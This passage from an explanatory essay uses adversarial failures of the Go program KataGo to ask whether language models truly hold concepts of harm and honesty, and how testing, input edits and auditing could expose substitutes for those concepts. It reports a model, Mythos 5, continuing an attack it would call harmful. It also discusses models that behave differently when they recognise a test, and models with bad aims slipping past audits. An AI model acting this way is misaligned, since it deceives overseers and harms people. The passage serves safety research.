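| Copies of an imitating model answering each other's questions | high | low | medium |
| Auditing tools | low | medium | low to medium |

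The incentive is high when training maximizes the helper's score. Imitation is safer because training doesn't reward a model for answers that people would not have given, but Gleave notes that imitation reaches only about human performance. Developers who want better performance have to use the riskier methods or find new ones.

The severity of mistakes matters as well as their frequency. In Go, a mistake can lose at most one game. But if a mistake about harm does as much damage as 10,000 ordinary tasks do good, one such mistake per 1,000 tasks does ten times as much damage as those tasks do good, even without an opponent trying to cause it.

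### Concepts that a model can explain

Language models can define harm and honesty, apply these concepts to difficult cases and discuss objections, while KataGo's network can do nothing comparable with rings. This ability is a strong reason to doubt that language models lack concepts of harm and honesty. The experiments on emergent misalignment are another, because they found internal representations of bad conduct that influence behaviour.

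But the argument's conclusion is about aims, and a system can have a concept without acting on it. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 continued its attack in situations where, if asked, it would usually say the attack was harmful. The objection therefore weakens the comparison with KataGo but not the conclusion. It also changes the remedy, because more examples of harm may not help much if a model already recognizes harm when asked.

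Russell's testimony suggests one way this separation could arise. A language model learns to imitate people's writing, and people write with goals, such as persuading a voter or selling a product. Russell expects the model to learn these goals as separate "modes" that different conversations activate. The goals need not be consistent, so a model might argue one side of a question with one user and the other side with the next. A model could then apply the concept of harm well when discussing ethics but give it little weight during a long technical task.

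Russell also told the Senate that there was no way to find out what objectives a language model has formed. His concern remains, although the claim is no longer quite true. Researchers have found and altered some internal features that affect a model's behavior, but they cannot yet list all of a model's aims or predict when each will become active.

### Intuition without logic

Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, has a different explanation for the Go failures. In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, Cohen describes the network as intuition and the search as logic, and argues that the programs have no bridge between them. A human player can work out what will happen in one corner and then change their view of the whole board. A Go program cannot revise its network's judgement in this way during a game. Training passes the search's results to the network, but only over many games.

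Cohen adds that people can analyse separate fights one at a time and add up the results, whereas a simple search has to handle the different orders in which the moves could be played. Three separate sequences of four moves each can be interleaved in up to 34,650 ways. When a ring looks safe and the play is elsewhere, the search may never examine the fight that matters.

If Cohen is right, the attacks are evidence of a poor connection between two parts of a program rather than of a missing concept. Language models did much better on visual puzzles when they could write code, which fits this view. But KataGo's network became much better at judging familiar rings after training on them, with no new connection to the search, so the network's own judgment must have been at least part of the problem. Cohen agrees that no single patch will be enough, and sees the known attacks as especially bad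 examples of a general limitation.

Better use of logic would probably help less with values than with Go. A Go program's search can follow a fight to its end, where the rules determine whether the ring survives, but no set of rules determines whether a plan is honest or harmful. A system could reason carefully about a plan's consequences and still have to judge them using its own, possibly defective, concept of honesty or harm.

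### How to look for a missing concept

Developers can search for failures directly, as the Go researchers did by training attackers. Members of an online computer Go group also do this by hand, according to an interview in Lantz's *Go Lives*. They look for positions that KataGo misreads so that its developers can train it on them. Finding a failure proves that the system has a flaw, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it has no flaws. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 random trials, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.1% of such trials. That figure applies only to trials chosen in the same way, so a tester who drew ordinary games at random would have learned almost nothing about how KataGo handles rings.

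A search for failures also needs a reliable way to recognize them. A lost game of Go is obvious, but a subtly dishonest answer may fool the person or AI system that judges it. A judge with the same gap as the system under test would count that system's failures as successes. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Exploitable by Default*, Gleave says that making a Go program very hard to attack would do little to reassure people trying to secure general systems, which have access to far more.

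Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a system keep learning while attackers practise against it, so that the attackers have no fixed target. But the version people use would then differ from the one developers tested.

Editing inputs is a more precise test of a particular concept. Wu broke KataGo's rings while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the error disappeared. A good test needs at least two edits, one that changes the right answer and one that changes the appearance of the case but not the answer. To test for honesty, for example, one could change whether a statement is true while keeping it equally believable, then change how believable it is while keeping it true. A model whose goal is only to be believed would respond to the second edit but not the first.

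Such tests require someone to suspect a particular substitute for the concept. Before the attack, nobody had a reason to test KataGo on rings with one stone changed. Each edit must also change nothing else, which is easier with stones than in a story about people, where changing one fact can alter what readers assume about the rest. A model that recognizes a test may also respond to being tested rather than to the edit.

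Checking a network's internals could reveal a substitute that has not yet caused a visible failure. Gleave rates auditing tools as relatively safe because the main system is not trained to satisfy them and has only indirect control over its own weights, which many of these tools examine. But internals are hard to interpret. For example, it is still unclear what the channels in KataGo that react to breaking a ring represent.

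Auditing tools also become less reliable when developers use them to choose between models. Suppose nine out of ten training runs produce a model with bad aims, and a check catches 95% of these while passing every good model. If developers repeat the training until a model passes, about 31% of the models they accept will have bad aims, because 4.5% of all runs produce a bad model that passes and 10% produce a good one. Gleave compares this to researchers tuning a system until it does well on a particular test set.

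Russell asks for stronger evidence than any of these methods can provide. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023, he proposes requiring developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it. At a minimum, they would have to prove that it will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal certain secrets or defame real people. He acknowledges that a system could meet these requirements and still cause harm.

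Such a proof needs an exact definition of what it rules out. Copying a program to another computer is fairly easy to define, but defamation is much harder because it depends on what is true, how readers will understand a statement and whether it damages someone's reputation. If developers used a network to judge these questions, the proof would depend on whether that network had learned the right concepts.
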